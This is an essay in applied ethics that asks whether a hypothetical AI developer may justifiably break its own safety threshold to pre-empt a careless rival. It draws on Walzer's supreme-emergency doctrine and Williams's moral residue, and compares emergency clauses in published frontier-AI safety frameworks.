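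The philosopher Brian Orend thinks leaders in a supreme emergency do wrong whatever they choose. If they kill civilians to save their country, they are not justified, but extreme duress may excuse them. Primoratz objects that governments make such decisions in committees, with time to weigh the options, and that Churchill's ministers were not acting out of "animal instinct". A company board with six weeks to decide would have even less claim to the excuse of duress.

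Orend also says that leaders in this position should exhaust the alternatives, announce what they intend to do, appeal to the international community, act only to survive, and have a reasonable chance of success. He offers these five rules as practical advice, but Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, argues that most of them make better sense as moral rules, because secrecy sometimes works better than publicity and desperate people may sensibly try even a remedy that will probably fail.

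As moral rules, they would place real demands on Lab A. An announcement would let outsiders challenge the lab's reasoning, though it might also prompt Rival B to move faster. The rule about motives would be especially hard to satisfy, since Lab A stands to make money from the release.

### An emergency without an enemy

The danger in Walzer's examples comes from an enemy, but Rival B does not want to hurt anyone. Sandin asks whether the doctrine also covers pandemics, earthquakes and other threats that nobody intends. In his example, farmers who live close to their pigs and ducks are about to pass on a deadly new strain of flu. They know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. The only way to save another community from being nearly wiped out is to isolate the farmers or force them to take drugs with severe, sometimes lethal side effects.

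Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine would cover this case, since a disease can destroy a community as surely as an army can. Lab A needs this extension, although its case is mixed. The farmers are blameless, Rival B is careless, and anyone who used its model to build a weapon would be malicious.

Sandin doubts that the supreme emergency doctrine is sound, whether or not the emergency involves an enemy. Suppose a small community can survive only by doing something that kills a much larger number of people, spread so thinly over the world that no other community is in danger. Walzer's emphasis on the survival of communities seems to permit this, which Sandin finds hard to accept. A defender could add a limit on total deaths, but would then give up some of the special importance Walzer attaches to communities.

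Walzer forbids any remedy that would cause an even worse disaster. Sandin's other worry is that, in the confusion of an emergency, it is hard to know whether a remedy will do so. The scientists who built the atomic bomb calculated that it would not set off a chain reaction throughout the atmosphere, but Sandin asks what would have happened if they had been wrong. Lab A should take this worry seriously because its remedy, releasing one unprotected model in the hope of stopping another, is so similar to the danger.

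### Lab A's case

Losing customers, or even going bankrupt, would not be a supreme emergency for Lab A. An epidemic that killed thousands would fall short of Primoratz's standard and probably of Walzer's. A pandemic that could destroy whole nations would be grave enough for Walzer.

Lab A would also have to consider how likely the disaster was. Walzer thought the bombing was easier to justify the more certain a German victory seemed without it. On the invented figures used earlier, Rival B's model adds one chance in fifty of a catastrophic attack each year. That risk is alarming, but Britain's defeat seemed far more likely in 1940. Walzer gives no way to weigh a small chance of an enormous disaster against a high chance of a lesser one.

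The danger is also not obviously imminent. Rival B's release is six weeks away, but an attack might come years later or never. Walzer has a less demanding test for when a country may strike first. The enemy must clearly intend harm and be actively preparing for it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel met this test when it attacked Egypt on June 5, 1967. Egypt had massed troops near the border and closed an international waterway to Israeli ships, and its president had said that the goal of any war would be Israel's destruction. Rival B is actively preparing a release, but it does not intend to harm anyone. Even if the requirement of intent does not apply when there is no enemy, Lab A must still show that waiting would greatly increase the danger.

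That depends on what an early release would achieve. Suppose it keeps Rival B off the market for the whole five months that Lab A's safeguard needs. Lab A's unprotected model then adds 2 × 5/12, or about 0.83 points, to the chance of an attack in that period. If Lab A had waited, Rival B's model would have added about 0.60 points, because it would have been available for three and a half months. So even if the early release succeeds, it makes people less safe for those five months.

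The benefit of Lab A's release could come later. Suppose a successful release also keeps Rival B's unprotected model off the market for another year, and Lab A's safeguard, once ready, removes the danger from its own model. Over the whole period, the public would be about 1.77 points better off than if Lab A had waited, or about 0.29 points worse off if the release failed. The release would then reduce the expected risk if its chance of success were above 0.29/(1.77 + 0.29), or about one in seven.

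A strict utilitarian might settle for that. Walzer would allow the calculation only once the danger was extreme and imminent, and Primoratz would want much better odds than one in seven. Both would also require Lab A to have tried the alternatives first.

Even a justified exception would have to end when the emergency did. Walzer says that leaders must look for ways out of a supreme emergency and take risks to find them. If Rival B cancelled its release, or a regulator stepped in, Lab A would have to withdraw its model until the safeguard was ready. It could do so if the model ran only on its own servers, but not if it had published the weights, because it could not get them back.

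### Three differences from war

Lab A wrote its own threshold, which has much less authority than the ban on attacking civilians. No army can cancel that ban, which Bellamy traces through many centuries and religions to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. A danger well short of Walzer's extreme might therefore justify departing from Lab A's threshold. But Lab A, unlike Churchill, can openly change the rule before acting. If six weeks is enough time to prepare a release, it is probably enough for the board to revise the framework and publish its reasons, which makes a knowing breach hard to defend as a last resort. Revision would remove the breach but not the danger to strangers, whom Lab A has a duty to avoid endangering whatever its framework says.

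Lab A would also be imposing a risk, whereas the British bombers were trying to kill people. Anscombe distinguishes between intending deaths and foreseeing them, and on that distinction an early release is easier to justify than the bombing. The release may also cause no deaths. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war* (2014), argues that Walzer gives too much weight to intention. He thinks that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something that they know will kill innocent people, even if they do not intend the deaths. His argument applies less directly to Lab A, which would not know that anyone was going to die.

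Walzer holds that soldiers who mean civilians no harm must still try to protect them, and must accept more danger to themselves to do so. The equivalent for Lab A would be to accept a financial loss. It could offer the model only to customers it had checked, or block all questions about biology until the safeguard was ready. If a limited release would do as much to forestall Rival B as a general one, Lab A could not justify the general release.

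Finally, the people whom Lab A would endanger are largely the people it hopes to save. German civilians died so that others could be free of Nazi rule, whereas almost anyone could die in a pandemic and so could benefit from its prevention. If an early release lowered everyone's overall risk, each person would have a reason to welcome it, much as patients accept a vaccine with rare side effects. This is probably the best argument for the breach, and the British could not have made it about German civilians.

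Lab A would still need people's consent even if its release made them safer. Walzer imagines that the Allies had needed to bomb French cities as they bombed German ones. He expects everyone would have found this harder to defend because the Allies were fighting on behalf of the French, though he insists that French and German civilians had the same rights. Like the French in his example, the public would be in danger from its own protector. People also could not opt out of the release the way a patient can refuse a vaccine, and they would be relying on the company's own estimate that it made them safer.

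## The wrong that remains after a justified breach

Suppose Lab A's case meets every condition that Walzer or Primoratz would set, and the company ought to release its model. It will still have broken its word to employees, customers and legislators, and exposed strangers to a danger they never agreed to. On Walzer's view, these people still have grounds for complaint even if the release was right, because leaders who override civilians' rights incur guilt even in a supreme emergency. The work of the British philosopher Bernard Williams supports the same conclusion, for reasons that apply well beyond war. Moral residue is the philosophical term for what is still owed or regretted after a justified failure like this.

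### Two obligations that conflict

Williams's *Ethical Consistency* (1965) compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and desire. If a woman believes that her train leaves at five and also that it leaves at six, at least one of her beliefs is false. Once she checks the timetable, she drops the false belief and has no reason to regret giving it up. But if she wants to go to a concert and also to see a friend who is in town for one night, she may choose the friend and still be sorry to miss the concert, because her choice does not show that it wasn't worth hearing.

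Williams thought that obligations resemble desires in that deciding one matters more does not show that the other was an error. Someone who fails the less important obligation may still have reason to regret it. One of his examples was Agamemnon, the legendary Greek commander who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail for Troy. *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics* (Queloz, 2024) quotes Williams as writing that only "a glib moralist" would call Agamemnon irrational for lying awake afterwards.

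Many philosophers have thought that real obligations cannot conflict, because a contradiction would follow. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) sets out the argument step by step. For Lab A, let P stand for keeping the promise and C for preventing the catastrophe, and suppose that only an early release would prevent the catastrophe.

1. Lab A ought to do P.
2. Lab A ought to do C.
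3. Lab A cannot do both P and C.

These statements are consistent. A contradiction follows only if one adds two principles. The first is the combination rule, which logicians call agglomeration: if someone ought to do P and ought to do C, they ought to do both. The second is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody is obliged to do the impossible. By the combination rule, Lab A ought to do both P and C. But Lab A cannot do both, so by the second principle it is not the case that it ought to.

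Anyone who accepts both principles must conclude that one of Lab A's two obligations was never real. Williams kept "ought implies can" and rejected the combination rule. Lab A can keep its promise, and it can prevent the catastrophe, so each obligation is consistent with "ought implies can." Williams added that people who know they are in such a conflict think they ought to do each thing, but not that they ought to do both together.

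Williams also stressed that such conflicts come from the facts. Lab A's obligations clash only because of Rival B's timetable and the five months its own safeguard still needs. In luckier circumstances, it could meet both. Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, takes Williams's main insight to be that even the wisest person cannot avoid every conflict. Williams allowed that some conflicts are people's own fault, and that the lesson then is to stay out of such situations. Lab A may need that lesson, because it made an unconditional promise during a race.

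Beirlaen finds Williams's solution "too crude", because people combine obligations all the time. In an example he borrows from John Horty, the law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist Smith ought not to fight. It clearly follows that he ought to perform alternative service, but the usual proof has to combine the two obligations. Beirlaen therefore lets two obligations combine only if the person can meet both, which preserves the conclusion about Smith. Lab A's obligations don't combine into a contradiction, because it cannot meet both.

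The repair may need more work. In standard versions of this logic, if Lab A ought to keep its promise, then it also ought to keep its promise or repaint its offices. The restricted rule lets this second obligation combine with the obligation to prevent the catastrophe, because Lab A can meet both by repainting its offices and preventing the catastrophe. But Lab A cannot prevent the catastrophe and keep its promise, so it can meet the combined obligation only if it repaints its offices. Beirlaen expects that technical problems may come up and leaves the details of his system for later.

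Lab A's promise remains an obligation on either version, so its managers don't need to know which version is correct. Matchett points out that people can't use any such logic to decide which obligation to act on, and that regret would be just as fitting after the other choice. If Lab A waits and Rival B's model leads to an epidemic, Lab A will have failed the people who died, even if waiting was right.

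### When an outweighed obligation still binds

Williams showed that an outweighed obligation can survive, but Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, complains that Williams never explains when it does. Philosophers such as David Ross, Alan Donagan and Philippa Foot think that only the winning obligation binds. On their view, someone who misses an appointment with a friend to help the victim of an accident has broken no binding obligation. Fives replies with two examples of justified lies. A person who lies to a killer about where the victim is hiding has nothing to regret, but a person who lies for good reason to someone who deserves the truth should still feel guilty.

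By that standard, Lab A's promise still binds. The employees and customers who relied on it did nothing to lose their claim, and they have not released the company.

Williams made a similar distinction in his 1978 essay *Politics and Moral Character*. Anyone would break a routine promise to save a drowning child, and it would be unreasonable to feel uneasy afterwards. The rescuer owes an explanation to the person they made the promise to, but that person could not reasonably keep complaining after hearing it. Politicians, by contrast, sometimes have good reason to lie, bully or break promises, and their victims can justly complain even when they understand why. Williams calls what is left over in these cases the "moral remainder".

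The drowning child would be a good defense of Lab A if the release were sure to work. A pandemic is far worse than one death, so perhaps a company that prevents a pandemic by breaking a promise owes only an explanation. But the release might fail, and Williams warns that when the stakes are very large, even a small probability can seem to justify an act, and people may then find their rights violated "for the sake of an outside chance". In the earlier calculation, Lab A breaks even at about one chance in seven, which is not much better than an outside chance.

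Williams also doubts that defensive or pre-emptive acts, or acts meant to secure an opportunity, have the same moral support as acts that do good more directly. Lab A's release is an act of this sort, because the lab hopes to win influence now and use it later to press for better safeguards. Lab A is therefore closer to the politician than to the rescuer, unless it has unusually strong evidence that the release will prevent an attack.

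### Agent-regret and reluctance

In "Moral Luck" (1976), Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Any witness would regret the accident, but the driver's regret will be different because he killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret. The driver's friends will rightly tell him he was not to blame, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed too easily. He may also want to do something for the family, even if he owes them nothing in law.

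Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, asks whether it makes sense for a driver who killed a child through no fault of his own to feel something like self-reproach. In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Jake Wojtowicz suggests that it can make sense because people understand themselves partly through the particular things they have done, and others can recognise this without blaming them. The driver need not think he was careless to find it terrible that he killed the child.

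The driver most resembles a developer that crosses its threshold by mistake, after careful tests have failed to find a dangerous capability. Lab A would cross its threshold deliberately, but Williams's idea also covers voluntary acts, which *Remorse* (Fetterolf, 2014) says readers tend to forget. Williams held that people can feel agent-regret without wishing, all things considered, that they had acted differently. If attackers used Lab A's model, its managers could believe that they had made the right decision and still feel that the deaths were partly their doing. They will have broken the promise even if, by luck, there are no deaths to regret.

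Williams had a practical reason for wanting politicians to feel uneasy about such acts. He argued that only people who are reluctant to do something disagreeable when it is necessary have much chance of not doing it when it is unnecessary. Nobody has a disposition that gets every case right. People judge partly by habit and feeling, and in a group their judgment also depends on which objections their colleagues will listen to. If Lab A's directors come to find breaches easy, they may stop asking whether the next one is needed.

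A utilitarian could accept this much and treat reluctance as a useful habit. Williams thought reluctance was also the correct response, because an act of this kind involves a moral wrong even when it is necessary. Walzer raises a further problem for the utilitarian: people are unlikely to go on feeling guilty once they believe that guilt is merely useful. A director who thought that Lab A had wronged nobody, and that her unease served only to make her careful, might soon stop feeling it.

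### Dirty hands

Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, called this the problem of "dirty hands", after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. People have dirty hands when they do wrong by doing what, all things considered, they ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer later used the idea, though not the term, in his account of supreme emergency.

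In one of Walzer's examples, a politician who has always condemned torture wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within a day, and he orders the torture of a captured leader who probably knows where they are. Walzer thinks that this may be the right decision and that the politician is nonetheless guilty of a crime. The politician must believe that he is guilty, not just feel sad as a soldier might about killing in a just war, because rules that people override "still stand". A good outcome does not absolve him, since "history has no powers of absolution", though the victims might forgive him.

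Walzer considers three views of what should happen to such a person. Machiavelli's prince does terrible things for the good of the state and wins glory if he succeeds. Machiavelli accepts that these acts are bad but never says what the prince should feel or what penalty he should face. The sociologist Max Weber sees the politician as a tragic hero who knowingly gives up his soul and suffers for it from then on. Walzer objects that this hero "himself fixes the price he pays", so the public cannot tell how much of his suffering is real.

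Walzer prefers the view he finds in Albert Camus's *The Just Assassins*, a play about Russian revolutionaries who kill and are then ready to die for it. He thinks Camus goes too far, but he likes the idea of a penalty that fits the crime, because it makes people look closely at the crime. He compares this to civil disobedience, in which people break the law for moral reasons and accept their punishment.

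An executive who followed Machiavelli would point to the lives saved, and perhaps to the company's larger market share. One who followed Weber might publish an essay about how painful the decision had been. Camus's model would require Lab A to accept a penalty, such as giving up its profits from the release.

Walzer admits that usually nobody can impose such a penalty on politicians. Lab A might at least face a fine in California, but the company would pay it, so the loss would fall largely on its shareholders, who may have had no part in the decision.

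Williams and Walzer agree that a justified act can wrong people, but they disagree about guilt and punishment. Walzer wants the politician to consider himself guilty and accept a definite penalty, after which his hands are about as clean as human hands can be. Williams asks only for "genuine disquiet", writing that "sackcloth is not suitable dress for politicians". His main concern is the victims' complaint, and he does not suggest that a penalty would cancel it. In his later work he criticised modern moral philosophers for putting so much weight on guilt. As Fives reads him, guilt can direct people towards those they have wronged, but shame is better at helping people understand what they have done and rebuild themselves.

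Each view corrects a weakness in the other. If paying a penalty removes a company's guilt, a rich developer could treat the penalty as a fee and budget for the next breach. But if Lab A only has to feel uneasy, it can decide for itself how uneasy to feel, which is what Walzer dislikes about Weber's hero.

### Whether regret shows that anyone did wrong

Some philosophers think Williams and Walzer read too much into these feelings. Foot argued that people can feel guilty without being guilty. Terrance McConnell distinguishes regret, which is appropriate whenever something bad has happened, from remorse, which is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong. We would therefore have to show that Lab A's managers did wrong before we could say they should feel remorse, so their remorse cannot be the evidence that they did wrong. Earl Conee, who denied that there are any real moral dilemmas,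 also thought such feelings could be explained without assuming that dilemmas exist.

Walzer accepts that guilty feelings can mislead. Firing squads sometimes load a few rifles with blanks, so that no member knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is justified, Walzer approves of this practice, which spares innocent men from feeling guilty. But a man who believes the prisoner is innocent, and takes part anyway for some overriding reason, should find no comfort in the blanks. Walzer infers this man's guilt from his belief that the prisoner is innocent, not from his feelings.

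The case for residue at Lab A also need not depend on how its managers feel, because it rests on the assurance that the company gave and then broke. The people who relied on that assurance can ask for an explanation and perhaps for compensation. Walzer notes a similar suggestion by Robert Nozick, that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations.

Even so, a person can owe compensation without having done wrong. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. He should pay for the furniture, but few people would say he wronged the owner. If Lab A is like the hiker, it owes an explanation and compensation but no apology. But the comparison is weak, because the hiker had promised the owner nothing and did not put the owner's life at risk.

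### Whether a company can carry residue

Walzer and Williams wrote mainly about politicians. Giorgini (2023), in *Machiavellian Variations on Walzer*, also holds that dirty hands is above all a problem for politicians, because their decisions have extremely serious public consequences. The same reasoning could apply to Lab A, whose release might affect millions of people. Williams noticed that business people do many of the same disagreeable things as politicians but attract less criticism, partly because they claim to be serving themselves. Lab A can't use that excuse, because it claims to act for the public.

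But a company has no feelings, so it may seem that only people can carry residue. Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that corporations are not morally responsible for anything, because what people call a corporation's acts are really its members' acts. On this view, if anyone did wrong in Lab A's release, it was only the directors and managers who approved it.

Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can be responsible in its own right, because its decision-making procedures give it intentions distinct from those of its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit later showed how much a group's decision can differ from its members' opinions. Suppose Lab A's three directors agree to release the model only if the danger is near and releasing it would avert that danger.

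| | Is the danger near? | Would the release avert it? | Is the release justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two conditions separately and follows the results, it will release the model, although two of the three directors think the release is unjustified. Those two can say they opposed the release, and the third can say he could not have brought it about alone. Pettit concludes that unless companies themselves can be responsible, nobody, or nearly nobody, will be responsible for some serious wrongs. The directors chose this way of voting and could have stopped when they saw the result, so they are responsible for a bad procedure, but that may be a much smaller fault than endangering the public.

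Philosophers also disagree about whether a company can feel guilt. Margaret Gilbert thinks a group can, if its members are jointly committed to feeling guilt as a body. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have states that play the role of guilt, such as recognising a wrong and being disposed to make amends. Amy Sepinwall objects that an agent without emotions is not a proper target of blame.

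Lab A can owe people something while this dispute is unresolved. The company made the promise, so it owes the explanation and the repair, even if its chief executive leaves. Agent-regret is for the individuals who took part to feel. They should beware of a corporate version of the firing squad, in which a safety team, a risk committee and a board all approve the release and each assumes that another made the real decision.

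### Acknowledgement, repair and reluctance

Lab A should first acknowledge to the people it wronged that they have a complaint. Explaining why it acted is not enough. Williams worried about the politician who explains himself and then sincerely thinks his victims are being unreasonable. A statement that Lab A had honoured the spirit of its framework would have the same fault.

Repair depends on what people have lost. Lab A could let employees who joined because of the threshold leave on generous terms, and let customers out of their contracts. The risk to the public, most of whom will never deal with the company, is harder to repair. Lab A could pay for better detection of new diseases or for stocks of protective equipment, which would reduce the danger it had helped to create. If an attack followed, Lab A would owe the victims far more. Wojtowicz looks to tort law, which deals with compensation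 for harm, and to restorative justice, which often brings together those who caused harm and those who suffered it. He has blameless accidents in mind, but Lab A chose to take the risk, so it should offer at least as much.

Reluctance is the hardest of the three to check from outside, but there would be some visible signs. If the old threshold still stands, Lab A must apply it to its next model and cannot cite the first breach as a precedent. It should also listen to the employees who argued against the release, and not push them out, because its staff may be less willing to object to a second breach after the first.

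## The view that a commitment may lapse when rivals ignore it

Walzer and Williams both assume that a rule still binds the person who justifiably breaks it. Some people would deny that Lab A is still bound. On their view, a sensible developer limits itself only on the understanding that others will do the same. Once a rival ignores the limit, the commitment lapses, so a developer that goes ahead breaks no promise and has nothing to apologise for.

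A commitment can lapse when rivals ignore it if it really was conditional on their restraint. Someone who says "I'll drive you to the station if it rains" can stay at home on a dry day. Thomas Hobbes put a similar condition on most moral rules. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that a person who kept all his promises where nobody else did would only "make himself a prey to others". He thought people must always want such rules to hold, but need not act on them without some security that others will too.

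Hobbes had in mind people who might lose their lives, whereas Lab A would lose customers. Lab A's threshold also states no condition. Its managers could say that everyone understood one to be implied, but a company that publishes a threshold to reassure people about its conduct in a race can hardly claim later that the threshold applied only if there was no race. Developers that want such a condition can state it, as several have done.

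### What developers have written

In September 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, drafted a sample clause for cases where other developers' work poses unacceptable risks. The clause lets a cautious developer keep building more capable models if that developer has exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer must then admit that its own work is no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, quotes the clause in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), his defence of the new version.

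The same month, Anthropic included a clause for an "extreme emergency" in its first policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced it with a footnote about lowering safeguards. The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) hardly needs an exception, because the company has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. In the table, "the Trust" is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

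| Text | Trigger | Who approves | Limits | Disclosure | Must the developer admit danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's model clause, 2023 | Others' work poses unacceptable risk, and the developer has tried everything else | Not specified | Keep testing; keep working with governments on limits for everyone | To staff, board and state authorities | Yes, including from its own models |
| Anthropic, 2023 | "Extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, where AI would help in defence | Board, after consulting the Trust and government authorities | None stated | Public case "to the extent possible" | Not from its own models |
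| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Board, in consultation with the Trust | No floor for safeguards; must press the US government to regulate | New text published before it takes effect | Yes, from AI systems overall, including its own |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Rigorous confirmation that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | No meaningful rise in overall risk; safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's | Public notice of the change, with evidence that its safeguards are stronger | No |
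| Anthropic, since February 2026 | None needed | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Must delay in two defined situations | Published risk report, with redactions | Yes, if absolute risk is significant |

In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its safeguards if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, but it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. In 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer that seriously endangered the world by lacking equivalent safeguards. It now reasoned that it might lower its own safeguards in that case because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

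These texts would apply differently to Lab A. METR's clause would require Lab A to try everything else first. Anthropic's 2023 clause would probably not cover a rival that is merely careless. The 2024 footnote probably would, and Lab A could use it before Rival B released anything, since the footnote covers a rival "on track to imminently pass" a threshold.

Under OpenAI's clause, Lab A could not release its model in its current form. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the clause also covers a rival that has developed one without releasing it. Rival B's unreleased model might therefore count, if Lab A could confirm that it existed and lacked safeguards. But Lab A would have to keep its own safeguards stronger than Rival B's, and it has no working safeguard. Lab A would also have to avoid meaningfully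 increasing overall risk, and until Rival B released its model, Lab A's would increase that risk by the full two percentage points.

The requirement to remain more careful than the other developer usefully limits how far standards can fall. If every company adopted it, the least careful one could never use the clause, because it would have no less careful rival. The others could lower their standards towards that company's level, but they could not push one another below it.

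OpenAI's safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI invoking the clause or telling the public that it had adjusted anything.

### The versions in force

Anthropic's current policy is Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework, and linking to the April 2025 update, when it classed its Astra model as "Critical" on September 1, 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices, including structured safety arguments before major training runs continue.

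OpenAI also offers a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under California's AI law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice. Under this document, if a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not release it without further safeguards. The rule has no exception for careless rivals. OpenAI also compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, so a rival's release in 2026 cannot make OpenAI's model look less capable. Anthropic's 2024 policy likewise used online resources from 2023 as its baseline. With a fixed baseline, competitors do not affect the test for danger, although a company can still consider them when it decides how to respond to the result.

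Other developers have addressed the problem less directly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the twelve companies with frameworks. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did. Meta's threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere would presumably not meet it. xAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to release a risky model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks, a test broad enough to include arguments about rivals.

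### The 2023 clause and Walzer's conditions

Anthropic's 2023 clause comes closest to Walzer's doctrine. Walzer requires a danger of an unusual and horrifying kind but accepts a threat to a single nation, whereas Anthropic required a global catastrophe. Like Walzer, Anthropic required the danger to be imminent. It also required the catastrophe to be likely, a point on which Walzer gives little guidance.

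In Walzer's examples, the danger comes from an enemy. Anthropic's example was similar, a "clearly bad actor" such as a rogue state, and Rival B does not fit that description. "Such as" leaves some room for other cases, but a company that merely tests its models too little would be far from the example.

The clause is weaker on last resort. Anthropic would have had to believe that catastrophe was likely if nobody stopped the bad actor, but not to show that it had tried other remedies. The clause also set a low standard for effectiveness, since AI needed only to be "helpful" in the defence, whereas Primoratz would want very strong reasons to think that the remedy would work. Even so, Anthropic imagined using AI against the danger itself, which is more direct than launching a product in the hope that a competitor will change its plans.

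Walzer expects leaders to return to the ordinary rule as soon as the emergency ends. Anthropic called the loosening an "emergency response" but gave no end date and did not promise to restore the old restrictions. But it did require consultation with governments and a public case where possible, which would have exposed its reasoning to some challenge.

Walzer's account and Anthropic's emergency clause differ most on guilt. For Walzer, the rule still stands when leaders override it, so they do wrong. Anthropic placed its clause inside the procedure for updating its policy, so it would have changed the rule before acting and would not have been guilty of breaking it.

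### The commitments tied to competitors

Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite by pointing to a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint may only give the lead to the least careful developer. Appendix A of the new policy therefore contains promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises are closer to Hobbes's condition than anything else in these frameworks.

Two of them can require Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the company's threshold for automated AI research. One applies when Anthropic is clearly in the lead, and the other when all its close competitors can show that they are being careful. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model.

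Neither promise to delay covers Lab A, because its rival is both close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to. If four competitors could show that their models were safe and only one could not, Anthropic would have no duty to match the four by delaying its own.

Karnofsky thinks these promises do little good or harm as written. He resists stronger ones because Anthropic often cannot know how capable its competitors' models are or how well the competitors protect them. A promise to pause without proof that others were being careful could force a costly halt that nobody thought wise.

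Anthropic added a procedural check for decisions that depend on what rivals are doing. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Trust must also approve it. When absolute risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

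The rule prevents two executives from deciding alone that a competitor's carelessness excuses their own company's risk. But Anthropic does not define "major role", and the executives making the case would have some influence over how large that role appeared. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model. It promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the approval rule does not mention those analyses.

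Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. If the company applied "unavoidably" strictly, Lab A's argument would fail today, because Rival B's release is still six weeks away and Lab A has not yet shown that nobody can stop it.

### Karnofsky's case for revising early

Karnofsky defends the rewrite in his own name, for reasons somewhat different from the company's. He does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He objects mainly to how the old thresholds affected the people who had to apply them.

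He intended safety frameworks to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He never intended them to bring about a long voluntary pause. In his view, they worked best when a goal was ambitious but achievable. For example, Anthropic's commitment to protect its models against jailbreaks brought together teams with different priorities, and he believes the company would not have achieved its current protection without it.

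The requirements for the next thresholds were much harder to meet. Staff generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers once its models could greatly strengthen weapons programmes or speed up AI research. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then unless the company paused development, perhaps for years, or prioritised security so heavily that the effect was similar.

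This put pressure on risk assessment. If Anthropic's staff found that a model had crossed one of these lines, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky thought this would gravely damage the company and do the public little good. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to find that the model lacked the capability, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he says he felt the pressure. He expects staff to find it easier to report a worrying finding honestly now that it no longer requires a halt.

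The argument is credible, since a severe penalty for bad news gives people a reason not to find any. But the new policy may shift the pressure to judgments about competitors, because Anthropic must delay if it is clearly in the lead and so now has an incentive to conclude that a competitor is close. A company could also keep a strict threshold and reduce the pressure by letting outsiders judge whether a model has crossed it.

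Karnofsky's other argument concerns the "grey zone", his term for the period, which can be long, when a company can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, including a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

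METR's clause assumed that a company invoking it could warn the authorities of immediate catastrophic danger. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake, because by the time the danger can be proved, it may be too late to prevent. If a company paused before it could prove the danger, he argues, people would think it was raising a false alarm, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

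Karnofsky admits that it would not obviously have been wrong for Anthropic to keep its old promise until it had to invoke an exception. But staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans, one listing safeguards that the company could realistically build and another listing those that would make the risk very low. He also expects that invoking the exception in the grey zone would have alarmed nobody, and that other developers would have learned that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He prefers a "principled revision" made in advance, with reasons that people can examine.

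Karnofsky thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, and not only because of its consequences, but he has little confidence that anyone can specify those circumstances beforehand. His argument gives little support to Lab A, which kept its threshold unconditional until a competitor was six weeks from release. If Lab A revised the threshold now, it would be making the kind of last-minute change he wanted Anthropic to avoid.

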